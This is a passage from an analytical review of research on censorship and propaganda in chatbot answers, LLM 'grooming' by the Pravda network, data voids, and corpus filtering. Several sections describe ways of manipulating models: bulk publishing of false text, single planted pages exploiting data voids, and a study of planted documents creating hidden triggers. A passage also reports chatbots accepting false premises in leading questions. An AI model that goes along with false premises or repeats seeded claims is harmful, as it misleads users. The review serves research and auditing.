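To detect an omission, a checker has to compare the answer with something else, such as the same model's answer in another language. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) put the same sentences to seven American models in simplified and traditional Chinese, which are so similar that differences in grammar or translation could hardly affect the results. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, its answer in simplified characters covered farming, music and festivals, and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. Its answer in traditional characters described mass surveillance and camps.

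Ahmed and colleagues found that four of the seven models gave significantly less opinionated answers on sensitive subjects in simplified Chinese than in traditional Chinese. A developer's rule about the Uyghurs would presumably apply in both scripts, so the difference suggests that the training text is responsible. They also asked about 491 ordinary nouns to check whether the models just wrote differently in the two scripts. This control is limited because people in Taipei and Beijing might write differently about Xi Jinping even without censorship, while they would probably write about ordinary objects in similar ways.

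Censorship doesn't easily explain their results on refusals either, because five of the seven models refused more often in traditional Chinese, the script used where the press is freer. The researchers counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias, which seems too loose a standard. Missing facts and refusals are different problems, and this study has better evidence for the first.

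Comparing different models can reveal an omission that one model makes in every language. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from several countries to describe 2,371 political figures. They recorded, for example, whether each description accused the person of a particular kind of crime. If at least 80% of the models made the accusation, the researchers counted an omission for any model that didn't. Baidu's chatbot, Wenxiaoyan, rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out something that most other models included, which a count of refusals alone would have missed.

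The results depend heavily on which models are in the group. Noels and colleagues warn that their mostly Western group may exaggerate omissions by other models. The method can also miss omissions. If all 14 models answered and only the three Chinese ones left out a fact, the other 11 would make up 79% of the group, just under the 80% threshold for counting an omission. The models reached that threshold on at least one crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Some of the models with the most omissions also gave shorter answers, which have less room for detail. The method also doesn't show whether a model lacked a fact or withheld it.

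Researchers can check answers against an independent list of facts instead of relying on the models to agree. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) prepared 90 questions on subjects censored in China, with more than 1,500 facts that the answers could include. A grading model recorded whether an answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact. This separates omissions from falsehoods, which most of the other studies don't do.

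The researchers found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models usually gave false or incomplete answers to these questions but occasionally answered correctly. The training text must have contained the facts in those correct answers, so later training is the more likely reason the models usually leave them out. This is the most direct way to separate the two causes, but it doesn't help when a model never produces a fact. The model may not have learned it, or later training may suppress it every time. The researchers also preferred questions that sometimes got truthful answers, so their results don't show how much of what Chinese models leave out is information they have learned.

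Their list of facts isn't fully independent, because it came from 20 answers per question by an American model, GPT-4.1-mini. A second American model checked the facts, and each fact had to appear in at least three of the answers. These checks remove many errors, but the list still lacks anything GPT-4.1-mini consistently leaves out. For the factory explosion, a hospital's records or the inquiry's report would be a better source for the list than another chatbot's answer.

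### Every account leaves something out

No answer can include everything. A paragraph about a city leaves out nearly all of what happened there, and someone who calls every gap an omission can accuse any writer of bias. Noels and colleagues accept that there is no universal standard for which facts are relevant.

The definition of omission avoids much of this problem because it counts a missing fact only if including it would change the reader's conclusion. ChatGPT's answer in simplified Chinese could have left out the Uyghurs' festivals without misleading anyone about how the government treats them. But leaving out the camps makes "some tense relations" sound like ordinary friction between neighbours. Researchers could test whether a missing fact matters by giving one group of readers the original answer and another the same answer with the fact added, then asking both what they conclude.

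Whether an answer should include a fact depends on the question. Someone who asks which bridges a city built in a given year doesn't need to hear about a protest, but someone who asks how the year went probably does. A fact doesn't belong in an answer just because it would change readers' conclusions, since true facts can mislead. If an answer about a factory explosion added that one of the dead workers had once been late for a shift, some readers might blame him for the explosion. The added fact should bring readers closer to what they would conclude from all the available evidence. Checkers can usually judge this for a factory accident that had a public inquiry, but it is much harder for a protest whose records censors destroyed.

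## Deliberate seeding, gaps in coverage and live search

Censors remove some reports, but on many subjects no reliable outlet ever published one. A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable material. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd described the problem for search engines in a 2019 report. If only one page answers a question, a search engine ranks it first, however poor it is. A chatbot that searches the web has the same weakness, and it is harder for readers to tell that the evidence is thin when they see a fluent paragraph based on three unfamiliar blogs than when they see those blogs in a list of results.

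People can also publish false text in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it, a practice called LLM grooming. Grooming and data voids could each explain why a chatbot repeats an official falsehood, but they would produce different patterns of error.

Suppose friends of the ministry set up 200 websites that all claim that no one was hurt in the factory explosion and that a safety inspector had taken bribes. The national press has reported the four deaths, but no reliable outlet has written about the inspector. If grooming works by volume alone, a chatbot should repeat both claims. If voids are the problem, it should get the deaths right and repeat only the bribery claim.

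Both explanations can be part of the cause, since a grooming campaign might succeed only where it happens to fill a void. The disagreement is over whether publishing in volume can also work on subjects that already have good coverage.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of grooming is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that translate and republish articles from pro-Kremlin sources. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Bergmanis and colleagues cite this estimate and kept the network out of TildeOpen's training data. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian website, the project thought its figure was probably too low because its sample left out some of the most active sites.

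People who suspect grooming argue that so much text with so little apparent effort to reach human readers must be meant for machines. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported evidence that the grooming was working. It tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although the Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network.

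The network's purpose is inferred from its behaviour. Its owners may want to influence chatbots, or they may just want to show their funders a large number of articles. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

In another test later in 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, looked for Russian sources of every kind. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Maristany de las Casas (2025) reports in *Talking points* that 18% of the 300 answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state, such as RT, the foreign ministry or a site tied to an intelligence agency. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

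The wording of the question made a large difference. ISD asked about each topic in three ways:

- neutrally, for example what the main obstacles to peace were
- with a slant, for example why Ukraine was refusing to end the war
- with a demand for evidence, for example details of how Ukraine and NATO were dragging out the war for profit

The share of answers with a Russian state source rose from 11% for the neutral questions to 18% for the slanted ones and 24% for the demands.

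A chatbot can cite a state source without saying anything false. Quoting Russia's foreign ministry on Russia's position is ordinary journalism, and some of the demands had true answers. Researchers count citations partly because they are easy to count, and FDD chose them for its own audit because no universal standard exists for measuring bias. The count still matters when readers can't recognise the source. Three times, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes, and listed it beside reliable sources. A reader who looked only at the web address would not have seen RT's name.

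### Thirteen questions, 416 answers

Alyukov and colleagues tested grooming against data voids as competing explanations. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. They recorded whether each of the 416 answers confirmed the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

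Only 21 answers, or 5%, confirmed a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited Pravda sites, nearly all of them from Copilot. The results depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" | 96 | 0 |
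| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | "Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile?" | 160 | 20 |

Four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports". Presenting a false claim that way makes it seem more credible than it is, even though the answer doesn't confirm it.

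Alyukov and colleagues conclude that voids explain the pattern better than grooming does. If millions of articles had swamped the chatbots' search results, Pravda links should have appeared on the broad questions too, and none did. The result is fairly convincing on that point, but it rests on very few questions. Three of the four chatbots contradicted their earlier answers only 3–4% of the time, so asking the same question 32 times adds much less information than asking 32 different questions. The researchers also wrote the narrow questions to match particular Pravda stories, so these questions were obscure and also unusually close in content to a Pravda page. The study can't separate the two effects.

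They also consider whether the network is aiming at voids, and think it isn't, because it translates pro-Kremlin articles whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a good argument about intent but a weaker one about effect, because a publisher that puts out 10,000 articles a day will cover many subjects nobody else has written about without having to look for them.

Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that NewsGuard's findings are compatible with those of Alyukov and colleagues, since propaganda does best on obscure subjects. In an October 2024 commentary, months before the March audit, NewsGuard's co-chief executive had blamed data voids for the spread of Russian disinformation by AI models (Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*).

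Neither study can show whether the network has affected models through their training data. Counting Pravda links measures only retrieval, and counting false answers doesn't distinguish between falsehoods from retrieval and those from training. An October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that nearly the same small number of planted documents can alter the behaviour of models of different sizes, but it tested hidden triggers rather than beliefs about facts.

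### How 33% and 5% can both be right

The mix of questions could account for most of the difference between NewsGuard's result and the later one. Suppose chatbots repeat a false claim in 1% of answers about well-covered events and 30% of answers about obscure ones. Auditors who ask only about obscure events will find a rate of 30%. If only one in ten of their questions is about an obscure event, they will find a rate of about 4% for the same chatbots. To choose the right mix, researchers would need to know what people ask chatbots, which is why Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on it.

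The phrasing of the question also matters. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, which assumes that he did. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had, and told the chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no". A chatbot can correct the claim by answering "no" to the second question, but it has to challenge the person asking the first.

A much larger study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested six chatbots on details from that day's BBC news. Models that got 88–96% of ordinary questions right scored 19–70% when the researchers added a subtle error to the question. The most easily misled model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. These errors had nothing to do with propaganda, so audits that use leading questions partly measure a general tendency not to contradict the user.

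Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers about the factory explosion. In 10 it repeats the false claim that no one was hurt, in 15 it says that reports conflict, in 10 it refuses to answer, and in 65 it says that four people died. The failure rate is 10% if only the false claim counts, 25% if "reports conflict" also counts, and 35% if refusals count too.

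Some audits count non-answers as failures, so their failure rates overstate how often chatbots repeat falsehoods. In its June 2025 test of 11 chatbots, NewsGuard (2025) found false information in 94 of 330 answers, or 28%. It reported a failure rate of 40% because it also counted 38 answers in which the chatbot gave no real response. The distinction matters most for Chinese chatbots. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven of them failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots, mainly because the Chinese ones often declined to answer.

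Failure rates rise further when a test adds more criteria. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots in which answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Just under 36% of those answers contained a factual error.

NewsGuard's 33% covers only answers it classed as repeating a claim, so refusals don't explain it. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard included answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation. They also complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions or its coding rules, so outsiders can't check how much those answers affected the figure.

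Timing may have helped the chatbots in the later test. Wide publicity for NewsGuard's report in March partly filled the gap in coverage, and by late April the web had many more pages explaining that Zelensky had not banned Truth Social. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, saw something similar in its own trial, which found 39 major chatbot errors in five months. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, but others kept giving wrong ones.

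The 33% figure is best read as a result for deliberately difficult questions, and the 5% figure as a result for a mix of easy and difficult questions in a format that made correction easy. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user encounters a Russian falsehood.

### The audits of 2026

Newer tests suggest that chatbots now handle known foreign falsehoods fairly well. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

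One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and all six chatbots challenged the question.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct. Meta AI failed on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it; the real source was a fake video. Meta AI's statement that it could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached.

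The experiment also compared chatbots with ordinary search, which earlier audits had rarely done. For this comparison, NPR counted only complete failures: a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the claim at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by this standard. Both cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate.

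The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims for which it produced a summary, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Many people see these summaries without choosing to ask an AI anything. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine claims in Google's summaries had no support in the pages they cited.

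Google objected that such questions are rare, and that many of the answers scored as failures included useful context. The first objection is fair when estimating how often users are misled, but less so when asking what happens to users who have already heard a false claim. After NPR shared the failures with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions, but that doesn't show whether it would do better on 15 new claims.

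With only 15 claims, each one accounts for almost seven percentage points, so a few unusual choices can change the result a lot. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro, of Princeton, tried to solve this problem by testing on a larger scale. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), a preprint of their study that PNAS published in December, describes software that samples documented Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and writes questions from both. Because the software writes the questions, nobody can hand-pick the ones that chatbots get wrong.

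For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. They checked whether each answer repeated a Kremlin narrative, whether it gave the Kremlin's view without correcting it, and whether it cited a known propaganda site. They found that fewer than 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives, even when the question was about one. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

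The models' strengths differed. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin narratives. So a ranking based on one of these measures could mislead someone who cares about another.

This is the best evidence so far that leading models do not routinely repeat Russian propaganda. It is weaker evidence about falsehoods, because an answer can align with a narrative and still be true. The large sample reduces random error, but the results may not apply to other governments or languages.

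### Live search and thin coverage

Web search makes chatbots much more accurate about recent events. When Suzgun and colleagues turned it off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, because the models' training had ended before the events took place. The questions were multiple-choice, and in a one-day check the models did noticeably worse when they had to write their own answers. But the benefit of search is too large for the question format to explain.

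Over 70% of the errors also began with search, when the chatbot found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When it found the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five languages. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, so they often missed details that only the local report contained. The BBC had published those details in Hindi, so the gap was partly due to the chatbots' choice of sources.

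In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) experimented with genuine voids. They invented 56 harmless false claims on subjects with little or no reliable coverage, for example that small aircraft at an air show were all painted red. They published a single web page about each claim and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. When a chatbot used or cited the page, it added a warning only 26.8% of the time, and sceptical questions made little difference.

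This is stronger evidence about voids than Alyukov and colleagues had, because Guerra and colleagues knew which page had introduced each claim. It also suggests that a false claim can reach chatbots' answers without millions of copies if nothing reliable competes with it. However, Guerra and colleagues' questions named the invented subject, as if the user had already heard of it. A page could also "turn up" in an answer that cited it without endorsing it, so 31% isn't the rate at which the chatbots presented the claims as true.

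Scarce information and false information also tend to occur together outside the laboratory. In *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data*, Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues (2026) studied the COVID-19 vaccine rollout in six European countries and found that misinformation was more common in periods with little reliable information. The void explanation predicts this correlation, but a wave of rumours might also crowd out good reporting. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools were similarly wrong more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

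For official falsehoods, the most important gap in coverage may be the first few hours after an event. On the day of the explosion, the ministry's statement may be the only account online. Even a chatbot that searches perfectly will then find "no one was hurt" and nothing to contradict it. This can happen without any deliberate seeding, and the ministry would appear on most lists of reliable sources. The best the chatbot can do is attribute the claim to the ministry and add that nobody else has confirmed it.

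Blocking known bad sites helps only a little when a chatbot can find the same text elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began using the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. The change can't have been complete, because Alyukov and colleagues still found Copilot citing Pravda sites in late April.

### When the search results are state media

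A government can also influence retrieval by publishing news without inventing stories or hiding who wrote them. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. The questions asked which country each territory belonged to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. For Crimea, for example, the languages were Russian, Ukrainian and English.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question first without any documents, then with Wikipedia articles, and then with the state media articles closest in meaning to the question. In one version of the state media test, a question in Russian came only with Russian state articles, and a question in Ukrainian only with Ukrainian ones. In the other, the articles came from a pool that included every claimant's state media.

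The researchers checked how often the answers agreed with Wikipedia and measured bias by comparing the rate in the language of the country that controls the territory with the rate in the other claimants' languages. If those rates were 80% and 40%, the relative difference would be 100%.

Giving the models only state media from each question's own country moved their answers toward that country's claim. The effect was strongest with the English articles, which are aimed at foreigners. With these, the relative difference rose above 100% for Llama and Command-R. So a model asked a question in Arabic diverged more, on average, when given that country's English articles than when given its Arabic ones. The English articles may be more one-sided, or the models' answers may shift more readily when the text is in English. Li and colleagues think both are likely, but did not measure how much each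 contributes.

Giving the models a mix of the claimants' articles made their answers more consistent between languages, but less accurate when judged against Wikipedia.

State media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2. Fetching Wikipedia articles raised agreement in 7 of 8, as expected, since answers were scored against Wikipedia. The drop with state media is more informative, but for some territories the disagreement is about who should govern, which an encyclopedia can't settle.

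All four models are old by 2026 standards, and Li and colleagues recommend repeating the test with newer ones. The setup was artificial, since a real search would also return private newspapers. It is closer to a real search in languages such as Turkmen, where state outlets supply much of the web text and a chatbot that searches in the user's language may find little else.

### Few known falsehoods, but lasting favourability

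Chatbots now reject most of the foreign falsehoods that auditors put to them. But Waight and colleagues found that where a government controls the press, the same companies' models still describe it more favourably in that country's language. Both results can be true because the two kinds of study test different things.

The audits test claims that have already attracted attention. NewsGuard catalogues a falsehood after someone has investigated it and explained why it is wrong, and a chatbot can often find that explanation or a similar one. Wack told NPR that fact-checking articles may also greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, describes a famous case in which this worked well. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all but DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian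 atrocity. A false statement by a provincial ministry that no journalist has checked would not appear in such an audit.

Fact-checkers can rebut a particular claim, but nobody publishes corrections for tone. A model can correctly state who shelled a monastery and still describe the rest of the war in one side's vocabulary. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It compares how models frame the war in Ukraine, including their emotional language and choice of place names, and reports stable leanings even in models that look neutral on ordinary accuracy tests.

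The studies also differ in language. NPR, NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions in English, where reliable reporting is usually easiest to find. ISD used five languages and found little variation between them, but all five were Western European languages with a large free press. That result fits the finding that favourability follows press freedom. Even a widely spoken language can lack reliable coverage of a particular subject. Greene and Shapiro report that in a separate test, on voting in the 2026 American election, every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English.

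Training a model for a country's language doesn't guarantee that it will resist propaganda for or against that country. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models with a common base, each adapted for a different community, on ten contested narratives about the war. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation when asked in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most firmly. Four models are too few for a general rule, but an audit in one language can't establish that a model is reliable in others.

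The missing test would use false claims that a government made to its own citizens, in their own language, before anyone had debunked them. Researchers could build it from old cases in which the truth came out years later. They would ask about each claim, using a model whose training data ended before the disclosure and letting it search only pages from that time. Its answers would show how a chatbot handles an official falsehood that people still believe.

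## Finding false official text in a training corpus

To keep the ministry's "no one was hurt" out of a model, a developer would first have to find it among the trillions of tokens in a training corpus. That is too much text for people to read, so software has to search it. The software could block certain websites, remove text on certain subjects, look for the wording of known official texts, or use a language model to check each claim. Most developers already run a quality filter over their corpus, which might also remove some falsehoods.

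### What quality filters favour

A quality filter is usually a small program that scores each page, and the developer keeps the high-scoring ones. OpenAI trained GPT-3's filter to distinguish Wikipedia, books and other chosen text from random web pages. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a test of a rebuilt version of this filter on about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Among opinion pieces from American school newspapers, longer articles scored higher, and those that used "I" or "you" scored lower. An article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food.

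According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), when developers take Wikipedia as the standard, their filters mostly keep third-person prose in a neutral, semi-formal register, with clear declarative sentences. Press releases are generally written in the same style.

Many newer filters select pages for educational value instead. For FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb, a large model scored sample pages from 0 to 5, and a small model was trained to imitate the scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, used a model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the increase was larger with two similar filters. Depending on the filter, 5–7% of the pages went from failing to passing at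 a threshold of 3. Official statements tend to be written in roughly that style already, so they get the same benefit.

The filter for *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models, uses criteria that include "factual reliability" and credible sources. But a small classifier with access only to the page has to estimate accuracy from how the text is written, so it may rate the ministry's well-written denial as reliable.

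### Blocking by domain

A blocklist of websites takes the least effort, but it misses official text that other sites have copied. Only about 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated articles were on known government or news sites.

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured the same weakness for Russian propaganda. They collected 2,183 pages that search engines had returned in January 2024 for queries about twenty pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. One narrative was that sanctions against Russia mainly harm the European Union. Trained coders judged that 388 of the pages supported the narrative in question.

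A blocklist combined from four public sources found 137 of those pages, or 35%. More than half of all the pages it flagged didn't support the narrative. Of the 251 supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper taz arguing that the sanctions had hit Europe like a "boomerang". A longer blocklist would catch that page only if it included taz.

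A text can support a Kremlin narrative without stating a falsehood. Another of the twenty narratives was that the United States strives for global dominance, which plenty of Americans would accept. So the test measures how well a blocklist finds a government's message. Finding the government's false statements would be harder.

### Who decides which outlets are controlled

A developer who doesn't want to judge outlets could use someone else's ratings. State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used, sorts outlets into seven categories, from state-controlled to independent public media. State Media Monitor's *A Typology* describes editorial control as harder to assess than funding or governance. The project relies partly on interviews with local experts and journalists, according to its *2025 State Media Study* (2025).

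| Outlet | 2022–2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Agency for Global Media | Independent, state-funded and state-managed | State-controlled | State-controlled |
| PBS, the American public television network | Independent public | Not in the database | Independent public |
| BBC | Independent public | Independent public | Independent public |
| Al Jazeera | State-controlled | State-controlled | State-controlled |

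The US Agency for Global Media runs Voice of America and funds other networks for audiences abroad. State Media Monitor downgraded the agency in 2025 because the Trump administration had taken direct control, frozen funding and purged the management. The project's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025, since updated) adds evidence from January 2026. An executive had reportedly urged editors at Voice of America's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump.

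These are good reasons to be wary of what Voice of America publishes now. But Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to pages from every year, so 58.3% of the American state media pages in their English data, about 9 million, counted as controlled. Under the 2024 ratings, none would have. A developer who blocked controlled outlets would have kept a 2015 Voice of America report in a corpus built in 2024 but excluded it from one built in 2025, though the report had not changed.

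The label also covered too many outlets. Li and colleagues listed Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia under the agency, so both were labeled as controlled too. State Media Monitor now limits the rating to the agency's own broadcasters and says the networks the agency funds need separate assessments.

Li and colleagues plan to fix the dating problem by matching each page to the rating from its own year. That would help with recent pages, but the ratings start in 2022, nine years after FineWeb's earliest crawls.

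Even with better dates, the ratings would measure state control rather than truth. State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* gives strong grounds for calling the network state-controlled. Members of Qatar's ruling family hold its top posts, and outside estimates put the state's share of its funding above 90%. Al Jazeera denies that the government controls it, and Nieman Lab notes that people have argued about how to classify it since it was founded. Its English service has won praise for its reporting on wars and political crises, but its coverage of Qatar's rulers is far more timid.

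State Media Monitor's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)* describes two serious failures in the latest review. The BBC admitted that its editing of a Trump speech wrongly suggested he had directly called for violent action, and the British media regulator found that a documentary about Gaza had materially misled viewers. The BBC's rating stayed the same because neither showed that the government controlled its editorial decisions. That is right for a rating of government control, but a corpus filter that used the rating would keep a transcript of the misleading edit and discard an accurate Al Jazeera report from Gaza.

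### TildeOpen and blocking by topic

Sorting a corpus by topic is now routine. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues divided their web pages into 24 topics, one of them politics, and each topic into 20 levels of quality, so they could choose how much to take from each of the 480 groups. A developer worried about official falsehoods could take less politics, but a ministry's false denial and the inquiry report that contradicts it would probably be in the same group, so the developer would lose some of both.

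The Latvian company Tilde went further and filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen, its model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had filtered training data in this way before. They used two filters and justified them differently.

The first filter blocked websites in every language. The list included outlets that the EU has banned since March 2022, sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted, the Pravda network, and other known sources of disinformation. For the banned sites, Bergmanis and colleagues describe the filter as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. The EU's rules prohibit broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, but it is at least debatable whether training a model on it counts as either. Still, a developer that follows a published legal list doesn't have to invent its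 own test for propaganda, and outsiders can check the list.

The second filter removed Russian text about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. Bergmanis and colleagues justified it by pointing to Russian law. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and other laws restrict what people may publish about LGBT rights. Russian text on these subjects over-represents the state's view because people who disagree can't safely write. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that people can express a range of views in the corpus's other languages.

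The argument explains why the Russian text is skewed, but it doesn't justify treating all of it alike. Meduza, an independent news site run from Latvia by journalists who left Russia, covers these subjects in Russian. A filter based only on topic can't distinguish its reports from the defence ministry's. The contrast with other languages is also oversimplified. TildeOpen was also trained on Hungarian, Serbian and Turkish text, and in Li and colleagues' data nearly all the state media pages from those three countries are classed as controlled, although their private press is freer than Russia's.

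Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may have removed social and cultural nuances, for example from forums where Russians discuss public affairs. It removed only about 5% of the Russian documents, leaving 77.5 billion Russian tokens, more than for any other human language except English, German, French and Polish.

They also expect that some propaganda got through. Nobody knows how much difference the filters made, because Tilde ran no formal test of the model's political bias and couldn't afford to train a second copy without them. TildeOpen shows that a small company can do this kind of filtering, but it doesn't yet show whether the filtering works.

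### Matching known texts

Text matching avoids the main weakness of a blocklist because it finds copies wherever someone has posted them. But it requires a collection of the originals, such as the 620,000 articles Waight and colleagues had. Copies of any text missing from that collection stay in the corpus.

Most governments don't hand out scripts for newspapers to print. If a minister denies at a press conference that people died, each reporter will word the denial differently, and there may be no original text to match. Matching word sequences also fails when the text has been translated, since a run of five Russian words won't appear in an English article.

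Matching can also flag the wrong pages. An inquiry report that quoted a long passage of the press release to refute it could match as well as a newspaper that copied the passage approvingly. Matching identifies only where the wording came from. Much of what governments publish is true, so someone would still have to decide which matching sentences are false.

### Having a model check each claim

The most direct method is to have a model extract every factual claim from a page, search for evidence and compare the two. Even before any searching, reading a corpus once takes about a third of the computing needed to train a model of the same size on it, so developers prefer small classifiers. The three that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested have about 110 million weights each and can process only 512 tokens at a time, fewer than many news articles contain.

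Tonneau and colleagues tested programs on an easier task. They gave each program a page and a question that stated the narrative, and asked only whether the page supported it. The program didn't have to find the claim or decide whether it was true.

| Method | Supporting pages found | Flagged pages that were supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 35% | 43% |
| SetFit, a small classifier trained on the coders' labels | 44% | 61% |
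| GPT-5-nano | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 73% |

Reading the page clearly works better than checking its address. But 18% of these pages supported a narrative, and when a filter's target is rarer, a much larger share of the pages it flags are mistakes. GPT-5.4's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the pages that didn't support one. Suppose a developer used it on a million pages about the war in Ukraine, 10,000 of which repeated a particular false claim. At the same rates, it would find 6,900 of those and wrongly flag about 54,000 others, so almost nine in ten flagged pages would be mistakes. It would wrongly flag a smaller share of the pages in a whole corpus, where most pages are about something else.

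Some classifiers have scored far better. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) cites one that told propaganda articles from mainstream ones with 99.7% accuracy, but a much simpler program based only on word frequencies reached 98.5% on the same collection. The two kinds of article evidently differed in vocabulary, so the classifier may have learned the writing style of particular sites, which would be little help in detecting a Kremlin argument published in taz.

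People find the task hard too. Two coders disagreed on 16% of the pages they both judged. They disagreed most over broad narratives, such as the claim that Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions (25%), and least over concrete ones, such as the claim that the Ukrainian army is weak because gay people serve in it (4%). Many official falsehoods are concrete, so it should be fairly easy to agree on whether a page repeats one, such as a claim that no one died in an explosion.

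When judging whether anyone did die, the checking model has the same problem as the model it is meant to protect. If it learned about the explosion from the forty news stories, it will check the ministry's claim against stories that repeat it and find that they agree. Searching the web helps only after someone has published the truth. In early 2003, no checker could have found the Iraq Survey Group's report, because investigators had not yet written it.

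### The argument against deletion

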